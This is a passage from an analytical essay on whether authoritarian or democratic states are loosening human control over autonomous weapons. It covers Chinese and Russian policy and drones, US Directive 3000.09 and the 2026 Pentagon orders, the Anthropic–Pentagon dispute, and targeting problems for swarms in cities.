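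Chinese officials have since repeated the commitment to human control without making it more precise. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (China Daily, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he had an obvious interest in making China look more responsible than the United States. China's foreign ministry told the United Nations in October 2025 that it supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first agree on what the treaty would cover.

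China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2025 and again in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, who calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Beijing can present itself as a friend of regulation as long as it also decides when conditions are mature enough for regulation. Its statements are therefore weak evidence that it will restrain itself, but they aren't evidence that it has decided to drop human control.

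### What Chinese officers write

Sceptics can dismiss China's official statements as "cheap talk", notes CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so the writings of Chinese officers and engineers are a useful supplement. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by CSET's Sam Bresnick, examines 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence-industry engineers and academics.

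Many of them saw AI as a unique chance for China to catch up with or overtake the United States. According to CSET, many also worried that the PLA was behind in developing and fielding the technology, and many feared that AI could cause a war to escalate rapidly and uncontrollably, possibly even to the use of nuclear weapons.

Engineers who object that the software isn't good enough will drop the objection once it improves, but people who fear uncontrollable escalation have more reason to worry as the weapons get faster. Of these worries, only the fear of escalation would give China a lasting reason to keep people involved. Even then, China might keep people in charge of missiles near American forces while letting drones find and attack trucks on a beach on their own.

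The articles are also fairly old. Most of the war in Ukraine, and nearly all the reported cases of drones choosing their own targets, came later. RAND (2026) has since compiled more than 100 articles that 16 PLA-affiliated journals published between January 2024 and July 2025, and has also analysed public statements by senior officers. The PLA regards AI as central to what it calls "intelligentization", the integration of AI into its operations and strategy, which is a top priority of Xi Jinping. Officers therefore have a career reason to praise AI in print, and the doubts they publish anyway probably deserve more weight than their enthusiasm. (A researcher who points out a gap may also be asking for money to fill it.)

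In a 2025 PLA report translated by a US Army research centre, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng predict that unmanned warfare will become "a primary mode of modern combat", according to the columnist Bill Gertz in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*. They discuss mobilising millions of civilian drones and killing enemy generals with drone strikes, but they also want the Communist Party to keep control of military operations.

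Zhao and Zhang's report supports Work's hypothesis less than its tone suggests. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board, but a remote pilot can still choose every target. Zhao and Zhang also want the PLA to teach its troops to put self-sacrifice above self-preservation, which would be odd advice for an army that expected machines to do most of its fighting. They are officers writing about political work, and they don't set the rules for using weapons.

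#### Officers who have to ask first

In November 2026, writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, complained that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. They pointed to Delta, the system Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information. American analysts doubted the Communist Party would let officers make the decisions themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

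Other PLA specialists share that doubt. Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA makes political commissars equal to commanders, and that this dual command "may hinder rapid AI decision making". Sam Bresnick thinks centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from making full use of software that advises commanders.

If the party doesn't trust its officers and the war moves too fast for headquarters to make each decision, China could accept slow decisions, or it could have headquarters write the target profiles and let the weapons act on them, as Work's hypothesis would predict. Wortzel and Bresnick seem to expect slow decisions. But both mainly discuss how commanders make decisions, and an army that makes poor use of AI advice at headquarters might still find it easy to launch drones with a target profile. Their argument is a reason to doubt that the PLA will be good at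 fast, AI-assisted warfare, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the PLA will require a person to approve each strike.

China is also studying the war in Ukraine. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes this study as the most systematic of any outside power, but notes limits to what China can learn from a war it isn't fighting. One limit probably concerns human control. Ukrainian and Russian crews find out within days whether a drone that chooses its own targets hits tanks or tractors, while Chinese officers have to rely on exercises and on what the two sides choose to reveal.

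### Procurement and swarm demonstrations

Chinese procurement documents show some of what the PLA wants to buy, including technology unrelated to targeting, such as deepfakes. Even a request for a drone swarm needn't specify who will approve its attacks, because the PLA can settle that later in its orders and training.

Demonstrations are also weak evidence of how swarms would perform in combat. On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed the whole launch process of Atlas, a swarm system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) relays an article by the state-owned electronics group CETC, which says China is moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment and large-scale application". CETC works on these swarms, so it has a reason to describe them as nearly ready. It also concedes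 that flying hundreds of drones together doesn't prove they would be effective in combat.

The blog Hive Security reports that a single Atlas operator can control 96 drones. If all 96 found targets at about the same time and the operator spent ten seconds on each, approving the attacks would take 16 minutes. The drones would have to wait, more people would have to help, or the operator would have to approve targets in batches. This suggests that carefully approving each target would be difficult in a large attack, but it doesn't show which of these solutions the PLA has chosen. The PLA might also use the system against a few targets that people have marked in advance, with many of the drones scouting or jamming.

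Some of the most impressive demonstrations resemble combat even less. In August 2026, researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an set a record with 116 underwater drones, which manoeuvred together in a 50-metre pool for about 34 minutes without human intervention, according to Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*. The drones had no weapons, so the test is evidence of progress only in navigation and coordination.

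### The HG-STR paper

In May 2026, researchers at the same university published a method for controlling a drone swarm, and newspapers around the world described it as a Chinese algorithm for finding and killing everything. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reported that the method could let drones destroy every designated target across a vast area. DroneXL (2026) relayed a claim of a "100% kill rate" in simulation but advised readers to be very sceptical of it.

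The paper's abstract is more modest. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*, address the problem of a swarm whose radio network keeps breaking into pieces. They call their method Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning, or HG-STR. It works roughly as follows:

- Each drone builds its own graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points stand for drones, moving targets and areas to search, and a neural network learns what the connections between the different types mean.
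- A memory component carries information forward in time, so that the drone doesn't keep changing its mind whenever it loses sight of something.
- A communication component selects the most useful and reliable messages from other drones when few can get through.
- A final network decides which object the drone should go to and how much of its resources to commit.

This is a more sophisticated way of dividing tasks than an auction. In the simulations, HG-STR improved the task completion rate by 37.14 percent over conventional rule-based methods. It made each decision in milliseconds, while methods that optimise the whole group's plan at once took seconds. The drones still succeeded in 94 percent of tasks when they could communicate only over very short distances.

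None of these results measures how often a drone would attack the wrong object. A simulator can give the drones their targets' locations, whereas a real drone has to use its camera to distinguish an army truck from a farmer's. DroneXL's coverage also added details to the method, describing graphs that include radar sites, forests and ridgelines, while the abstract mentions only drones, targets and search areas.

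#### What a research paper can show about policy

HG-STR has some military significance. The US government has designated Northwestern Polytechnical University as a developer of technology for the PLA, and a national laboratory for airborne sensing partly funded the research. The researchers evidently want a swarm that can search for targets and attack them while its communications are failing. An operator may then be unable to approve each attack or stop one.

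This could conflict with China's declared condition that, for a weapon to be acceptable, people must be able to suspend it at any time. As DroneXL says, the method is a published algorithm and not a fielded weapon. The PLA could use it to assign drones to targets that an officer has already chosen, or only while an operator's link to the swarm still works, or not at all.

The paper is good evidence that Chinese engineers are trying to make such attacks possible. It does not prove that China intends to drop human control, because the same reasoning would apply to the United States and other NATO members, which also work on autonomous swarms. The Pentagon has already tested one, Perdix. Evidence about policy would have to come from the rules for using the weapon, such as an order that allows crews to launch it without approving its targets.

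### Russia's words and weapons

Russia's declared policy on human control is compatible with almost any weapon. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) includes a Russian working paper from 2022 on how international law applies to these weapons. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that humans should keep control, but that each state should decide what form the control takes. It could say that a V2U without a modem is under human control because people chose its mission and target profile before launch.

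In negotiations, Russia has been more obstructive than China. At the CCW review conference on 16 November 2026, Russia objected to letting observers take part, including the European Union and campaign groups, which kept the conference from adopting an agenda. The Russian delegate nevertheless promised "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suggested that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons, which is plausible but speculative. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

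Russia's weapons are the strongest evidence that authoritarian states accept less human control. The V2U and the autonomous Molniya had no link that would have let anyone stop them, and Russia sent Molniyas towards a petrol station in a city. If Russia ever took human control to include the ability to intervene after launch, it has abandoned that requirement in practice.

Even so, authoritarian rule may not explain Russia's choices. Any army facing the same jamming would benefit from a drone that needs no radio link. And any disregard for civilians in the strike on the petrol station came from people, before the launch.

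### Cases that don't fit

Ukraine is the most difficult case for the claim that authoritarian states will be the first to accept less human control. The test near Chasiv Yar, if Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account is true, took place in 2024, before the first known use of the V2U in February 2025. The reported strikes in Crimea, and perhaps those by the Hornet, also count against the claim, although Kyiv assures the public that humans make the decision to strike. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators while people still decide whether to attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Kyiv's assurances suggest that public opinion, or opinion among Ukraine's allies, still matters to it, but they haven't prevented the tests.

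Israel fits this pattern no better, because it did not need an authoritarian rival's example to build a weapon that selects its own targets. It was a democracy when it introduced the Harpy, which picks out enemy radars by itself, decades before anyone claimed that China or Russia was about to drop human control. The Harpy is much less worrying than a drone that looks for people or vehicles, however, because it attacks only a very distinctive kind of military equipment.

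Diplomatic positions don't match regime type either. In the October 2026 vote at the United Nations, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Five opposed it: Russia, Belarus, North Korea, the United States and Israel. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The United States and Russia also took the same side when experts drafted the Geneva report that September. Human Rights Watch says both insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. According to RBC-Ukraine, the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. At the review conference in November, the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

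The diplomats who accused Russia of bad faith said the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. But the United States also resists a binding requirement for human checks, so it can't easily cite Russia's resistance as proof that authoritarian states are different. Antena 3 also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea opposed a new binding law, while China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, as did Ukraine despite its tests.

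A state's vote is poor evidence of how it uses its weapons. Governments may oppose a treaty because they think existing law is adequate or expect rivals to cheat, yet still require their own forces to get approval for every attack. They may also support a treaty they don't expect to pass. The votes do refute the claim that democracies want strict rules and authoritarian states block them.

### Regime type, war and jamming

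Russia and Ukraine are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They are fighting the same war under similar jamming, and both countries' industries can get small commercial AI computers, but Russia is authoritarian and Ukraine is a democracy. Both seem to have tried weapons that choose their own targets. Adding China and Israel to the comparison makes it easier to see which conditions occur together.

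| State | Government | Need in combat | Weapons that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Authoritarian | Full-scale war, heavy jamming | V2U and a version of the Molniya, probably |
| Ukraine | Democratic | Full-scale war, heavy jamming | Tests that a manufacturer and a minister reported; perhaps the Hornet |
| Israel | Democratic | Repeated conflicts, enemy air defences | Harpy, since the early 1990s |
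| China | Authoritarian | No current war | Research and demonstrations; no known use of such drones in combat |

On this evidence, a state need not be authoritarian to use such weapons, since Israel has used them and Ukraine apparently has too. Wartime need better explains when they appear. Under any type of government, a country that is losing soldiers and whose drones keep being jammed has a strong motive to let software complete the attack.

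Technical capacity also matters, but the war has reduced how much of it a state needs. The V2U reportedly runs on commercial hardware and widely available software, so building something similar doesn't require a world-class AI industry. China has far more factories than Russia or Ukraine, but Bresnick notes that it still depends on foreign chips for its most advanced AI and may lack enough skilled people. These limits would hold back ambitious military AI much more than a simple drone that looks for vehicles.

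Four cases can't settle the question, especially since China isn't at war. Its army has no opportunity to use autonomous drones in combat, so the fact that it hasn't done so isn't evidence of restraint. In a war over Taiwan, China would face heavy jamming and need to hit moving targets, so the wartime-need explanation would predict the same behaviour as Work's hypothesis. An American planner concerned only with what China would do in that war may not care which explanation is right.

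If war and jamming drive states to reduce human control, democracies will face the same temptation whether or not an authoritarian rival has gone first. The competition argument, that authoritarian states will drop human control and force democracies to follow, would then be wrong about the cause.

Regime type may still affect how states use these weapons. The best-documented Russian strike hit a petrol station in a city, while the reported Ukrainian uses targeted soldiers at the front or military sites far behind it. A government that answers to voters and depends on foreign aid has reasons to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, even if it uses them elsewhere. This seems to be the most defensible version of the claim that authoritarian states accept less human control, but the evidence for it is thin because most of what is known about Ukraine's targets comes from Ukrainians and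 their suppliers.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The best test would compare how authoritarian and democratic governments behave when they don't need autonomy. If Russian orders let crews launch target-seeking drones where radio links work and a pilot has time to look at the target, jamming could not explain those orders. A shortage of pilots might, so researchers would have to check whether Ukrainian units with the same shortage had the same orders. If Ukraine forbade such launches under the same conditions, the claim that authoritarian states accept less human control would be much stronger.

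A lasting ceasefire in Ukraine would offer another test, because it would remove the wartime need from both sides at once. Regime type would be a good explanation if Ukraine then restored human approval and Russia didn't, but a poor one if both or neither did.

For China, the most useful evidence would be a training manual or set of orders specifying who approves a swarm's targets and what the drones do when they lose contact. Instructions to keep searching for targets would support Work's hypothesis, while instructions to return home would count against it. If China exports its swarms, foreign buyers may also learn whether an operator can suspend an attack at any time, as Beijing's definition of an acceptable weapon requires, though the exported version may differ from the PLA's own.

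Most of the evidence on whether authoritarian states accept less human control is secret. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. China must review the legality of new weapons because it is a party to Additional Protocol I, but Mako says China reveals very little about how it does so. He adds that other major powers disclose similarly little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

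The secrecy also distorts comparisons. Ukraine recovers Russian drones and shows them to journalists, while outsiders have little reason to trust what Russia says about Ukrainian wreckage, and there is no wreckage from a Chinese war. Russia may look more willing than Ukraine to drop human control partly because its drones fall where reporters can photograph them. The United States publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, so anyone can cite its safeguards. In 2021, the American AI commission reported little evidence of equally rigorous procedures among competitors. Some competitors may have had no such procedures, but secretive states would have left little evidence either way.

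## Whether democracies are loosening their own rules

Among democracies, the United States matters most to the competition argument because it would have to fight China if deterrence failed. Its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is public and does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people, including some officers, believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against small drones, said that policy required "a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says "He is simply wrong." Anyone who shares Pelini's belief will mistake things the directive has always allowed for a recent loosening of the rules.

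### What the directive requires

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets a general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can exercise it by assessing an area and deciding to launch, after which the weapon may operate by itself. The directive also sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, so it does not ban them.

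Its testing rules are fairly demanding. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and they must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which matters especially for swarms. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. The armed services must also certify that operators understand what the weapon can and can't do.

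Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If engineers later change the algorithms or the intended targets substantially, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

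Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are the supervised defences against missiles and other equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need, though a waiver doesn't lift the testing rules or the law of war. Officials would probably use the waiver early in a war over Taiwan, so the review is mainly a peacetime safeguard.

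Suppose an American company built a copy of the Russian V2U drone with no modem. Since nobody could supervise it, it would need both senior approvals. Its makers would have to show that it stopped searching when it reached the edge of its area or ran out of time. The hardest requirement might be the principle that military AI must be "governable", which includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An operator couldn't deactivate the drone without a radio link, but its own software could make it disengage, and the reviewers might accept that. If they did, American forces could send it to hunt for vehicles that nobody had selected.

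Well before 2026, critics had noticed how much the directive permits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon had clarified the review process to make autonomous weapons easier to field. The Biden administration issued that revision, so the interest in easier approval predates the current government.

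### The orders of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, issued his memo as its AI strategy. The memo starts seven projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. The memo does not change who may approve an attack.

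It is more likely to affect human control through a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to eliminate "blockers". Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive even the testing rules that the directive's own emergency clause leaves in force. Hegseth did not specify whether he wanted it to. The under secretary for research and engineering, who has orders to remove obstacles as head of the board, is also one of the three officials responsible for deciding whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development.

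The memo's demand for speed also conflicts with the directive. Hegseth wants troops to report on AI tools within days and developers to update them faster than the enemy can adapt. An update that only corrects a fault would not be a problem, but one that enables a drone to attack a new kind of vehicle could count as a substantial change. It would then need two rounds of approval by three senior officials, which would take much longer than a few days. The Pentagon could resolve this by approving a broad set of targets at the start, which would keep the review in place but make it less informative.

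In April the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg obtained it, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter predicts a move from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too much on AI output and adds guidance on reducing civilian harm. The chapter is a forecast and permits nothing new itself, but officers who write weapons requirements will read it.

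A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The directive contains no such rule, so the statement describes policy accurately only if "critical" excludes many decisions. It is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis in practice, unless the official didn't count their software as AI.

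President Trump issued the most important order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive had appeared by late September. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal "a major change in autonomous warfighting policy".

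Rewriting the 2023 directive could change American policy, but Trump's memorandum doesn't determine whether the rules will become looser or tighter. The new directive must be consistent with a policy that all AI be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Read strictly, that would rule out a drone that has lost its link, which the 2023 directive arguably allows. This strict reading resembles China's condition that people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. But the memorandum also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the words "as needed" give officials wide discretion. The new directive would loosen American policy if it shortened the senior review, and tighten it if it kept the review and required a working link.

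Congress has limited power over the result because it has never made the directive law. A 2023 statute requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. Another requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Three days after Trump's order, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for these weapons, which went to the Armed Services Committee. If it became law, the Pentagon could no longer change the requirements on its own.

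### Who does the checking

Rules like these need people to apply them. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's "responsible AI" work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office in charge had filled three of its ten positions by February. By April, the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan. A working council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

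Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in weapons to be consistent with the plan that is 45 percent unfinished, and the senior officials must verify this at both reviews. If the plan's standards don't exist yet, or nobody is available to explain them, the officials have less to check a weapon against. The GAO was not examining approvals under the directive.

The GAO also surveyed officials who work on ten AI projects, including software that identifies targets. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an article by the American broadcaster NPR, published by KJZZ, gives their answers. Six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements didn't match the Defense Department's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment.

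These numbers are worrying, but they come from a small sample. The GAO looked at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if it had picked them at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The tenets are also only guidance in a 2021 memo, so a project that ignores them breaks no rule.

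Hegseth's enthusiasm for speed doesn't explain all the gaps. The council stopped meeting before he took office, and staff blamed competing work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. But the vacancies are now partly a choice, since officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was restructuring. The department accepted the GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not carried it out by 22 October. On 21 September, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies seemed to be putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

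### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new military headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable that the command's organisers issued on 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The organisers want to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Creating it requires an act of Congress, but the organisers wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation.

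Despite the command's name, its mission statement is mostly about "unmanned" equipment, which includes drones that people fly remotely. Its stated aim is to build this equipment cheaply and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used up. Whether a person or the drone chooses the target hardly affects that exchange. If a piloted drone cost $1,000, a version that finds its own targets cost $1,100, and both hit equally often, destroying a $50,000 truck would give an exchange of 50 to 1 for the piloted drone and about 45 to 1 for the other. To be worthwhile, autonomy would have to reduce the need for pilots or defeat jamming, and terminal guidance does much of both.

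The command could still weaken human control indirectly. A four-star officer whose career depends on fielding autonomous systems will press for faster approval. Only a few posts have holders who might resist, and the GAO found most of those posts vacant. But one headquarters could also train operators and record mistakes more consistently than the separate services do now, and the command's mission statement doesn't establish whether either effect will occur.

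### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest American dispute over autonomous weapons in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic said Claude was the department's most widely used frontier model, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to the Congressional Research Service, press reports said that Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, and that officials began to fear the company would try to restrict that use. The Pentagon then asked AI companies to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

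Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months for the changeover.

On 9 March Anthropic filed a complaint in a federal district court in California and a separate petition in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Californian court granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused its request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service says this second ruling undid the injunction, but that is doubtful because appeals from California normally go to a different court. Each ruling probably governed only the measures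 at issue in its own case. Both were preliminary, and neither decided whether an AI company may set limits on how an army uses its product.

Both sides referred to the threat from rivals but disagreed about timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, granted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that today's frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. In his January memo, Hegseth had described military AI as a race and ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to contracts for AI services within 180 days. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

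The Pentagon answers Amodei's objection by arguing that elected governments and their armed forces should judge whether a weapon is reliable, and that a company shouldn't be able to withdraw its software in the middle of a war. This is a better answer than pointing to the race with authoritarian states, since a weapon that picks the wrong targets doesn't help anyone win. Trump's June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It also tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

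That answer depends on how well the Pentagon judges reliability itself. The company's restriction is redundant if the Pentagon's tests are rigorous enough to fail an unreliable model. But if the Barrier Removal Board can waive those tests, the restriction may be the only safeguard left. Requiring uses to be "lawful" doesn't rule out unreliable models, because Congress has not legislated on how reliable the department's AI models must be, and a use that violates only the directive would still be lawful.

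The dispute was less about drones than its subject suggests. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The drones in Ukraine recognise objects with small networks on cheap onboard computers, while the largest models run in data centres, which a jammed drone can't reach. A limit like Anthropic's would matter more for software at headquarters that selects targets and sends them to weapons without a person checking them.

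### Britain and Ukraine

Britain's policy is close to America's. In a 2022 statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its defence ministry required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepted that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Like America's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase does not require a person to approve each attack, and the government could apply it more loosely without rewording it. A human approved the strike in the swarm test in Wales, but the policy may not have required it.

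Britain has at least kept reporting on how it applies its principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), written by the officers responsible for the subject across the ministry, covers progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice. But a ministry's report on itself is weaker evidence than an outside audit like the GAO's, and an equally critical British audit might find similar gaps.

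Ukraine is the clearest case of a democracy loosening human control in practice. Its official position is stricter than the American directive, but the reported strikes near Chasiv Yar and in Crimea appear to contradict it. Kyiv could call these strikes tests, but how much its official position restricts would then depend on how long a test can last and how many drones it can involve.

The three countries can't be ranked by their declared rules. The American directive is the most permissive on paper, but it comes with a published review procedure. Ukraine makes the strongest promises of human control, yet it apparently does the most without human approval. An American official who wanted to know how far allies would go should give Ukraine's reported strikes more weight than any of the three policies.

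### What voters will accept

Democratic governments might hold back if the public objected strongly enough. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, tested how firm such objections are. Earlier polls had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but those polls had asked about the weapons in isolation. Horowitz ran survey experiments that gave respondents different versions of a situation to see how the details changed their answers. People who read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them. Support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops.

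This is good evidence that talk of rivals can move opinion, at least in a survey, but weaker evidence for the competition argument as a whole. People can support developing a weapon and still want soldiers to approve its targets. The rivals in the experiment also did not have to be careless. Respondents may have reacted simply to the thought of a stronger enemy, and might have reacted the same way to news that China was building thousands of remotely piloted drones. A new version of the experiment could test this by telling one group that a rival had more drones and another that the rival's drones attacked without human approval. It should also tell some respondents about terminal guidance, since people may support autonomous weapons because they assume the only alternative is a drone that jamming can stop.

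The result also means that an official who wants fewer reviews because they are slow, or more drones because they are cheap, will win more support by citing China than by giving the actual reason. The reasons officials give in public are therefore imperfect evidence of why they acted.

### How much rivals had to do with it

Even taken at face value, the American documents rarely make the competition argument. Hegseth's memo describes a race in which the United States is ahead and must "build on its lead", but it names no rival country and doesn't claim that anyone else has dropped human control. The April doctrine comes closer, suggesting that the speed of future war and adversaries' "own advances in AI" may require "completely autonomous systems". But this concern is about how capable the enemy's weapons will be, and it would apply equally to a rival that kept a person in charge of every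 strike.

Only Trump's June memorandum refers to rivals' lack of restraint. It claims that competitors have used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It gives no evidence, though Russia's use of drones in Zaporizhzhia soon provided some. The memorandum does not conclude that the United States should do the same. It promises to accelerate "responsibly" and "in line with American values", and it blames past delay mostly on earlier administrations.

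Domestic politics explains several of the changes better than competition with rival countries does. In his memo, Hegseth complains about "utopian idealism" and diversity policies in the same passage where he demands models without usage restrictions. The June memorandum's rules on suppliers came just over three months after Trump broke with Anthropic, and Crowell & Moring read them as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Seven of ten oversight posts were also empty, which China's behaviour can hardly explain.

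Cost and the war in Ukraine better explain the new command, whose mission statement is about cheap weapons in large numbers. Hegseth compared the longbow to mass-produced drones and named the project setting up the command after Agincourt, where English archers beat a larger French army in 1415. After watching the war in Ukraine, a country would probably want such a force even if every authoritarian state had a person approve each strike.

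Industry was a force both for and against loosening the rules. Companies that sell autonomous drones gain from faster approval, and Hegseth wanted to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are putting into AI. But the firmest resistance also came from a company, which risked losing a large Pentagon contract.

Russia clearly caused the change in Ukraine, but it did so through invasion and jamming, apparently without giving up human control first. So rivals have influenced democratic policy mainly as ordinary military threats, and there is little sign so far that their disregard for human control caused the changes. However, an official could have several motives at once, and the classified annexes to both American documents may contain intelligence about China that would change this assessment.

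## Autonomous swarms in cities

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing. This is feasible for a weapon that hunts warships in the open sea but much harder for a swarm that would search a city, because the results there depend on what residents do and how often something harmless looks like a target.

### Targets, sensors and radios in built-up areas

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) contrasts the sky, where little confuses a sensor, with a war-torn street full of rubble, wrecked vehicles and civilians. Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example of someone at an upstairs window who may be a sniper or putting out washing. Whether that person is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and for whom. A camera records only shapes and movements, so somebody has to infer both.

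Objects raise a similar problem, because many in a city serve both soldiers and civilians. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A block of flats with an observation post on the roof may meet both conditions but stop meeting them once the observers leave, though it looks the same from the air. An electrical substation that supplies both a headquarters and a hospital may be a lawful target, but the attackers must consider the hospital when they judge proportionality.

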